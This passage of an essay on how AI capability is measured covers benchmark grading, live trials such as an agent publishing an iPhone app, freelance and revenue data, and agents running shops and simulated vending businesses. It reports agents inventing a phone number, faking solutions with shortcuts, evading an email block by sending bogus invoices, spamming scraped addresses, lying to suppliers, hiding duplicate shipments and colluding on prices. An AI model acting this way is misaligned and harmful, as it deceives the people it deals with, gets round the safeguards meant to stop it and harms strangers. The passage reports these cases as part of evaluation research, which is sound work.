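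Partial credit also makes AutomationBench look much easier. Artificial Analysis (2026) counts the share of objectives that an agent completes without breaking any guardrail, such as a ban on messaging the wrong channel. In July, Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6% under this rule. *AutomationBench-AA* now lists the newer Gemini 4 Neon at 79.3%, or 94% if guardrails are ignored. Zapier gives no partial credit, and no Gemini 4 model scores above 68% on its version. A company that wants to know how much work its staff would have to finish might prefer the 94% figure, but only if someone also checks for violations such as messages sent to the wrong people.

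GDPval's experts compare whole deliverables instead of using either kind of checklist. They can forgive a missing file name and notice a fault that nobody foresaw. A rubric covers only what its author thought of, but its narrow questions are easier to grade consistently. The AI judge on APEX-Agents agreed with human labels on 98.5% of criteria, whereas GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of whole comparisons. Chance agreement on the APEX-Agents criteria would be about 59%, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but still large.

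Even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can reject many correct deliverables when each one has to meet 50 criteria. The APEX-Agents judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an agent had met. If those errors were independent, it would reject 7% of perfect deliverables with four criteria and 60% of those with 48. DAYJOB's judge is more thorough, since it opens the files and recalculates values, but Finley and colleagues report no error rate for it, so some of the failures on DAYJOB could be the judge's mistakes.

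### The case for live trials

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that even messier benchmarks test the kind of work developers can train an AI to do by trial and error, because both the testing and the training need precise goals and an automatic check. AI may therefore improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test, and its scores will then overstate how well it does on other work.

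Benchmarks can also make AI look less capable than it is. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to screen out bots, may stop an agent that could have done the rest of the task. Long trials are too expensive to run by the hundred. For example, a researcher at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run.

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a complement. In a typical one, an agent works in a real setting on one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. People may help when it gets stuck, and researchers read its logs closely instead of calculating an average score. A trial need not have all of these features, so they count the compiler as an example although Claude worked in a closed environment. Their survey of ten earlier trials also includes a shop run by an AI agent.

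Trials in live settings are meant to find the best that AI can do under favourable conditions, because what is possible today with help and a generous budget may soon be cheap and common. People can therefore solve a CAPTCHA for the agent. An average score over many tasks instead measures how often an AI will succeed at ordinary cost.

### An iPhone app goes through Apple's review

In the first trial of the CRUX project, researchers asked an agent to build a simple app and get it into the App Store. They chose a simple app because they were more interested in the publishing process than the programming. A developer has to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and satisfy reviewers who can reject the app.

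The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The researchers spent about eight hours setting up a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail for it. After two dry runs without Apple's review, the agent took 45 minutes in the real attempt to write an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

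Building and submitting the app cost about $25, but the whole trial cost about $1,000. The agent spent most of the money checking every five minutes whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, it changed its method without being told to and cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. A benchmark that ended at submission would have left out this monitoring, and with it most of the cost.

It made two notable errors. It lost track of login details it already had, so a team member had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The researchers suspect it did so because they had told it that it was being evaluated. They noticed the fake number only later, and the app passed review anyway. The finished app works well except for a sound switch that does nothing.

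The team intervened five times but counts only the lost login as avoidable. The other four interventions dealt with Apple's requirements or faults in the set-up, such as a login that Apple does not let software approve and a scaffold crash. Counting this way is reasonable for measuring what the agent can do with a cooperative owner, but it would overstate what an agent could do alone, especially if nobody were willing to log in for it.

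Apple's review subjected the agent to a real institution's rules and delays, which the researchers did not control. But the reviewers had no particular reason to resist one harmless breathing app and raised no objections, so the trial did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. If that happened, Apple could tighten its checks, which would make the task harder for later agents.

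### Research questions without an answer key

The agents did much worse when the goal was original research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers could judge the results because they had spent months on the same questions.

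Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a top conference on each of two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives unfamiliar data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and a separate computing budget.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

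The agents began with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers the agents consulted pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither went back to look for a better approach, although each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

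A fixed benchmark would rarely expose these failures, because it specifies what to improve and how to measure it. The agents were better at engineering than some people had expected. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents were also more honest than many had feared. Seven of the 11 had expected them to select flattering results, but a review of the logs found no sign that they had misrepresented their experiments to make a paper look stronger.

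The scaffold was an obvious possible cause of the weak results, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without, but it too ran weak experiments and produced nothing novel. It also managed its resources badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

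### What a few live trials can establish

A single success proves that an agent can do a task but is weak evidence of how often it will. Even an agent that could publish an app only one time in 20 might succeed in a single trial. Two failures are also weak evidence, because an agent that could write an acceptable paper 70% of the time would still fail twice in a row 9% of the time. The research agents' logs are better evidence against them, because they show the same mistakes on two different questions and with a second model.

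Live trials are hard to repeat because the setting changes. For example, Apple may revise its rules, or a later agent may find an account of an earlier attempt online. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials are unsuitable for comparing models' success rates and recommend benchmarks for that purpose. Running later trials at the same workplace partly addresses the problem. In February 2026, Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave agents three tasks from his own job and found formatting problems and invented facts. Hong later tested newer models at Epoch AI, and they still fell short.

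When people help an AI during a trial, it is harder to tell how much credit the AI deserves for the result. In another trial in the survey, Claude Code and Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both failed and resorted to shortcuts that only appeared to solve the problem. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask testers to record the costs and when, why and how people step in, and to publish the logs so that others can check these records.

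They also want testers to state in advance what a trial is meant to measure. The C compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but users complained that it failed on a beginner's program without extra set-up. The compiler was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but much weaker evidence that they can deliver software people can use.

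The testers' choices can also affect the verdict. Kirgis's team picked the two questions, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and the results fit that view. The team discloses this and recommends that people with different expectations run such trials. It also collected predictions beforehand and released the experts' reviews. One of the two original papers has since become public, so other specialists can read the corresponding AI paper and judge whether its grader was too harsh.

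## Dollars earned, hiring and revenue as measures of ability

Clients and employers judge AI on real work every day, and their decisions affect prices, company revenue and job advertisements. Economic data might therefore show how capable AI is without anyone having to design a test.

People use "economic value" to mean three different things: the prices a benchmark attaches to its tasks, the revenue AI companies earn from customers, and changes in output or hiring across a market. None of these guarantees the others. An AI may solve test tasks priced at a million dollars and earn nothing, and clients may stop hiring illustrators because they expect AI to do the job, even if it then does it badly.

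### SWE-Lancer's million dollars

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, gives each test task a dollar value. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as over 1,400 real software jobs from Upwork with total payouts of $1 million. The payouts range from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In about half of the tasks, the AI has to change the code of an expense-tracking app, and automated tests check the result by operating the app as a user would. In the others, it acts as a manager and has to pick the freelancer's proposal that the real manager picked. The AI "earns" the full payout if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

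Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first results, earning about $400,000. On the half of the benchmark that OpenAI published, it solved 26% of the coding tasks and got 45% of the management choices right. Management tasks accounted for more than half the money, so the dollar total overstated the model's ability at freelance programming.

Those results are now out of date. OpenAI has since revised the public set, and *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) lists it with 198 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 81% of the public coding tasks, so the benchmark has little room left to separate newer models.

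*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* also introduces a benchmark of over 1,100 programming tasks, with estimated prices instead of actual payouts. The paper gives an average price of about $306 and a total value of roughly $1.6 million. But 1,100 tasks at $306 each come to only about $340,000, so the total needs checking before it is compared with SWE-Lancer's.

### When price tracks difficulty

Price is a fair guide to difficulty when jobs are similar, many freelancers could do them, and the client has to raise the offer until someone does the work. If nobody fixes a bug for $250 but someone does for $1,000, the bug was probably hard. It may still be easy for an AI, since the price of a SWE-Lancer job did not predict whether AI would succeed.

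The price of a task often depends on something other than its difficulty. A translation into Icelandic may cost more than one into Spanish because fewer people can do it. A logo costs more from a designer in Zurich than from one in Manila. GDPval multiplies hours by US median wages, so the same task would be worth less at most other countries' wages. A structural engineer charges partly for her signature, because she is liable if the beam fails. An AI that reproduces her calculations doesn't take on that liability.

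Clients can also misjudge how hard a job is. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* describes a client who offered an illustrator about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. At the illustrator's rate of $65 an hour, $500 would cover a little over half an hour per picture. The illustrator turned the job down. Another freelancer spent two to three hours fixing each card of an AI-generated tarot deck, whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet.

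AI also changes prices. Upwork (2026) reports that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. A benchmark still uses the old prices. If AI could do every SWE-Lancer job for a few dollars, clients would no longer pay $1 million for them, but the AI would still score the full amount on the benchmark. The same is true of the Remote Labor Index's dollars-earned metric.

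### What happened to freelance demand

In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a study of how AI is changing freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that clients' demand for services is shifting, that they want new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. The study compares AI-related work on Upwork with other work, adjusting for month and detailed category. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main differences, using data up to April 2026 and excluding the top 1% of prices.

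| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price postings | 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | 41% more |

So AI-related projects are mostly bigger, with about the same hourly pay. A 1.5% higher rate for 41% more hours would raise total pay by about 43%, which is not far from the difference in budgets. But the figures come from different samples of contracts, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

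The study reports these differences as associations and does not claim that AI caused them. Clients with large projects may be more likely to want AI in them. The figures also describe people who work with AI. A shop paying a freelancer to build a chatbot is little evidence of whether an AI could have built it alone.

Both companies have an interest in the results. Upwork makes its money from clients who hire freelancers, so it benefits if people believe that AI makes freelance projects bigger. It is also a customer of OpenAI, whose models power its assistant, Uma. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that the two companies are partners in AI training certificates. According to Upwork's own index, freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. The difference in posted rates is only 1.5%, which suggests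 that much of this premium comes from the kinds of work these freelancers do, although posted rates can differ from actual earnings.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on an independent working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one. Clients apparently began to treat freelancers as more interchangeable.

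Demand for some freelance work began to fall long before AI could match professionals. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* covers an analysis of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, which found that listings for easily automated jobs fell by 21% compared with those for manual jobs after ChatGPT's launch. The best models of that period were no stronger than GPT-4o, which later lost most of its GDPval comparisons. Many clients presumably found worse text good enough because it cost almost nothing. A fall in hiring can therefore show that AI is cheap and passable without showing that it is as good as the person it replaces.

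The loss of small jobs also shows up in the platforms' finances. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports that Upwork's chief executive told investors AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less. At Fiverr, a rival platform, active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, while average spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373. Multiplying buyers by average spending gives a fall in total spending of about 18%, from roughly $1.09 billion to $0.9 billion, although the article presents these figures as a sign that the money hasn't vanished.

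AI's failures can also create demand. Freelancer.com counted 87% more listings for correcting AI-generated work between August 2025 and June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Edgecliffe-Johnson describes AI agents that post jobs on Upwork to hire people for tasks the agents cannot finish, so far without much success. Growth in the market for AI-related work is therefore ambiguous evidence of ability, because some of it may come from people correcting AI's mistakes.

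Ordinary hiring shows similar patterns. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on vacancy data analysed by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. In France, vacancy growth since ChatGPT's launch was 12.4% lower than for other jobs in the same sector for every additional ten percentage points of an occupation's work exposed to AI. The figure was 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. The gap was absent before ChatGPT, appeared in the third quarter of 2023 and has since widened. It affects both experienced workers and beginners. The researchers cannot isolate AI's contribution, and some employers may have cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

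### More code, but few more releases

AI can also raise output without replacing anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

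The researchers looked at three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions for users) by 30%.

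Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside developers raised them by a further 20%, for a combined increase of about 32%. Agents that work on their own therefore seem to have added almost nothing at this last stage.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is:

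output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code coming in and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. A growing share of apps had almost no users. The data don't establish whether the new apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

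Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase could have come from projects that were about to speed up anyway. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no similar increase when people adopted coding tools without AI. They also cite a randomized trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, although more recent tools may do better. The study covers little of the software that companies write for internal use, but it is still good evidence that a large gain on one task can turn into a small gain in the finished product.

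### Missing ability or slow adoption

People may still review AI's code because AI can't review it well enough, or because companies haven't reorganized their work around AI. There is a wider dispute about which of the two reasons explains AI's modest economic effects.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they learn on the job, an ability AI lacks. A new editor may be less useful than an AI at first, but after six months she knows what her boss likes and which mistakes to avoid, while the AI starts afresh in every session. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending him away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

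Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that slow adoption doesn't explain companies' low spending on AI. An AI that really worked like a person would be easier to hire and onboard than a person, he says, because it could read a company's entire message archive in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and Patel argues that if AI could do their jobs, companies would be spending trillions on it.

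Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that after a capable model is invented, developers still have to build useful products, and people and institutions need time to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Adoption is even slower where a mistake could kill someone. On this view, AI could have an ability for years before it had much effect on the economy.

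AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). All three figures are unaudited and project a recent rate of sales over a full year, so they are not what the companies earned in twelve months.

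If the 2026 figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the wages Patel has in mind, and about 4.5% of the $3 trillion that US workers earn in GDPval's 44 occupations. Revenue is clearly not at the level he predicted for AI that could replace knowledge workers. But its growth shows that customers can start buying AI quickly, which counts against the idea that slow institutions explain the whole shortfall. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying access to an AI is much easier than reorganizing a company around it.

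The level of revenue is a poor measure of ability because it depends on price. An AI that does a $600 job for $5 adds only $5 to its maker's revenue, and competition between AI companies pushes prices down. Revenue can also overstate what AI achieves, since companies pay for experiments that don't work out. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist and adviser to Upwork, says in Upwork's announcement that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

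Cases where slow adoption can't be the explanation are more informative. Epoch AI tested new models on its own work, and they still fell short. Freelance clients, who can switch to AI without reorganizing anything, cut back on small jobs within months of ChatGPT's launch, but demand for larger projects has held up better. Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects of coding tools follow the release dates of major models. Patel therefore seems right that missing abilities explain much of the gap, even though revenue alone doesn't prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is more convincing for work that needs a licence or somebody to take responsibility.

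Slow adoption would be little comfort to someone worried about an AI with plans of its own, because such an AI wouldn't have to wait for a company to redesign its workflow. Revenue also doesn't measure how well an AI copes with opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for customers, but their staff, rather than their models, set prices, negotiate contracts and respond to rivals.

### Which work should count

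Even a perfect measure of value would mislead if the tests covered the wrong work. Wang and colleagues used an AI to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations and skills in O*NET, then compared the result with employment and pay. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the AI about 90% of the time.

The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, mostly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. They give little attention to other work that people mostly do on computers.

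| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The same imbalance exists for skills. Benchmarks focus on getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment by Wang and colleagues' weighting, and mostly ignore dealing with other people. The researchers attribute this to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to describe and their results easy to check.

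GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks. It covers 48% of job families and 59% of skills, compared with 9% and 12% for SWE-Lancer, though one task can be enough to count a job family as covered. The objection therefore applies strongly to SWE-Lancer and less to GDPval, whose occupations were chosen by total wages.

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by economic value. They argue that tests based on value treat AI as a replacement for workers, and they propose testing AI on what workers would like to hand over. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation.

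Reporters, for instance, most wanted help checking facts against reference material. In one GDPval task, the AI edits a story using a prepared packet of sources. In a JobBench task, the AI must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits, and identify the communities at greatest risk. The files can contradict each other, and the AI gets no credit for a correct fact that it reached through a faulty inference.

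JobBench has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, split evenly into an easier and a harder set. On the harder set, the best of 36 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9%. Top scores on GDPval were already above 70%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because JobBench awards points for chains of criteria while GDPval compares whole deliverables, but JobBench leaves more room for improvement.

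It breaks only partly with economic value. Li and colleagues kept occupations whose workers were reasonably willing to delegate, then ranked those occupations by total wages. They also kept only tasks on which the agents' trial runs, taken together, satisfied more than 90% of the scoring rules. This removes tasks with impossible or mistaken requirements, but also work that workers may badly want to delegate and no current AI can do.

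## Running a business among customers and competitors

In nearly all the tests described so far, nobody gains if the AI does badly. A shop's earnings, by contrast, depend on customers who want discounts, suppliers who want higher prices and rivals who want its customers. Several groups have therefore given AI agents a business to run, some in simulations and some with real money.

Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind in 2023. He suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn the money into $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), the AI would have to devise an original product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. Suleyman wanted to measure "artificial capable intelligence", the ability to carry out complex tasks independently (The Decoder, *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*). He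 expected AI to be creating and selling products by itself within two years.

A business that reinvested everything and made a 20% profit on each round of stock would need 13 rounds to reach the target of a tenfold return. That gives rivals plenty of time to notice a product that sells well and copy it, so the test includes some competition without anyone having to design it. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because the AI might have lost to competitors or never found a customer.

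### Real money and few customers

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents by letting them run businesses, has built something close to Suleyman's test. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The 15 businesses it lists, including Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, had made a total of 12 sales. Ten had sold nothing, and all 15 had lost money, from $18 to $503 each. The business with the smallest loss had no sales, so with sales this low, the ranking mostly reflects how little each business spent.

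In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reported worse results from an earlier trial, in which seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Together they spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models cost another $2,800. Most chose to sleep for much of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

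Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It got around the block by sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the programmers' forum Hacker News and sent them so much spam that one user complained publicly.

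These trials are poor evidence of how AI copes with opposition, because most of the businesses failed before anyone had a reason to oppose them. An agent with regular customers provides better evidence.

### Claude's office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email wholesalers and pay for help with physical work. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler.

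The shop lost money, partly through mistakes Claudius made when nobody was working against it. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where it was free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Claudius also lost money when customers pressed it for better deals. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, then used those codes to argue down the prices of later purchases. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, a dense metal novelty that had become an office craze. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that cost the shop $3 needs a list price of $4 to break even. When an employee pointed out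 the problem, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

Claudius was much firmer with obviously dangerous requests, and refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant ordinary requests, such as those for discounts. Each discount is harmless on its own, but a shop that grants every request for one goes bankrupt. If Anthropic is right, a model's resistance to one kind of manipulation is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

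### A better shop and new tricks

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the team switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a human before making a purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

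Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, who had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks a simpler change helped more, making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

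The customers' behavior also changed. Employees grew tired of asking for deals, which Anthropic acknowledges helped. The improvement therefore came partly from better models and tools and partly from fewer requests for deals, and the sales figures don't measure the two effects separately.

Employees who kept trying found new weaknesses. One engineer proposed locking in the price of onions for January. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose higher. At 80 cents, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Seymour and Claudius were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. In a vote on a name for the boss, another employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then announced that the colleague, Mihir,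 was the new chief executive, and the team had to step in.

Anthropic then gave the agents to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who tested the set-ups from both phases. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that these purchases ruined it financially. The reporters were trying to get free goods and were writing their story about their attempts to break the system.

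The most telling result from Project Vend is that the arrangement did badly among people who had just started trying to trick it, although it had begun to make money among employees who had lost interest in doing so. The two trials differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the customers' behaviour is the obvious explanation.

Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson has since made a much stronger claim for the office machine. He told Fortune (2026) that it did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He may be right about an office where people have tired of playing jokes on the machine, though his company runs it. Andon's earlier *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

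Andon has also moved to a harder setting. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where a Claude agent called Luna manages two human employees. Andon gave Luna $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. The founders say they want to learn what the agent can handle and are not trying to make a retail profit, so the shop's survival would not by itself show that Luna runs it well.

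### Vending-Bench 2 and its dishonest suppliers

Experiments with real shops are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon also runs simulations. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simulated vending machine over a very long period without losing track of what they are doing. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery date. Petersson also presents the benchmark as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which an AI would need to do in many scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

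Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds suppliers and customers who do not look after the agent's interests. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent cannot pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one thing and deliver another. Honest suppliers still bargain hard and may go out of business. Customers can demand costly refunds.

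A model can lose money here by trusting too much. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before it had an order specification, then found that the supplier had closed. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Andon finds that the best models work steadily through the year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for other suppliers.

The highest score in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's average balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. This estimate does not show what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn.

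The agents also cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 added a policy of hiding duplicate shipments to its notes.

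A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice or known what its competitors charge. Some of the money agents make on this benchmark may therefore come from tricks that would fail against a more careful supplier. But a high score does not require deception, since Andon never caught GPT-6 Astra lying.

### Rivals who answer back

In Vending-Bench Arena, several AI agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and make agreements, but the benchmark scores each one separately. A rival can see that its sales have fallen, work out why and respond, whereas the email in AutomationBench is fixed in advance.

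Inc. Russia reported in 2026 on a game in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5.

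Cutting the price by a cent is an excellent move if rivals never react, but a poor one if they react by the next morning. Suppose three machines share 90 customers equally at $2.15 a bottle. Each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If one machine cuts its price by a cent and attracts every customer, it makes $57.60 that day. Once the others match the cut, each makes $19.20, slightly less than at the start.

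Across the games in that series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also sold goods to its competitors at a discount on condition that they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. The contestants knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance as $11,182, but that is its score when playing alone.

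The September tests allow a direct comparison, because Andon Labs ran the same three models in both versions. Each model played alone six times, and then the three played four games against each other. The last column is calculated from the two averages.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
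| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Together, the three models made 22% less in competition than they did alone. GPT-6 Sol, the best model alone, was also the best in competition, winning three of the four games. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 swapped second and third place, but they were only $164 apart in the Arena, a difference far too small to be meaningful after four games.

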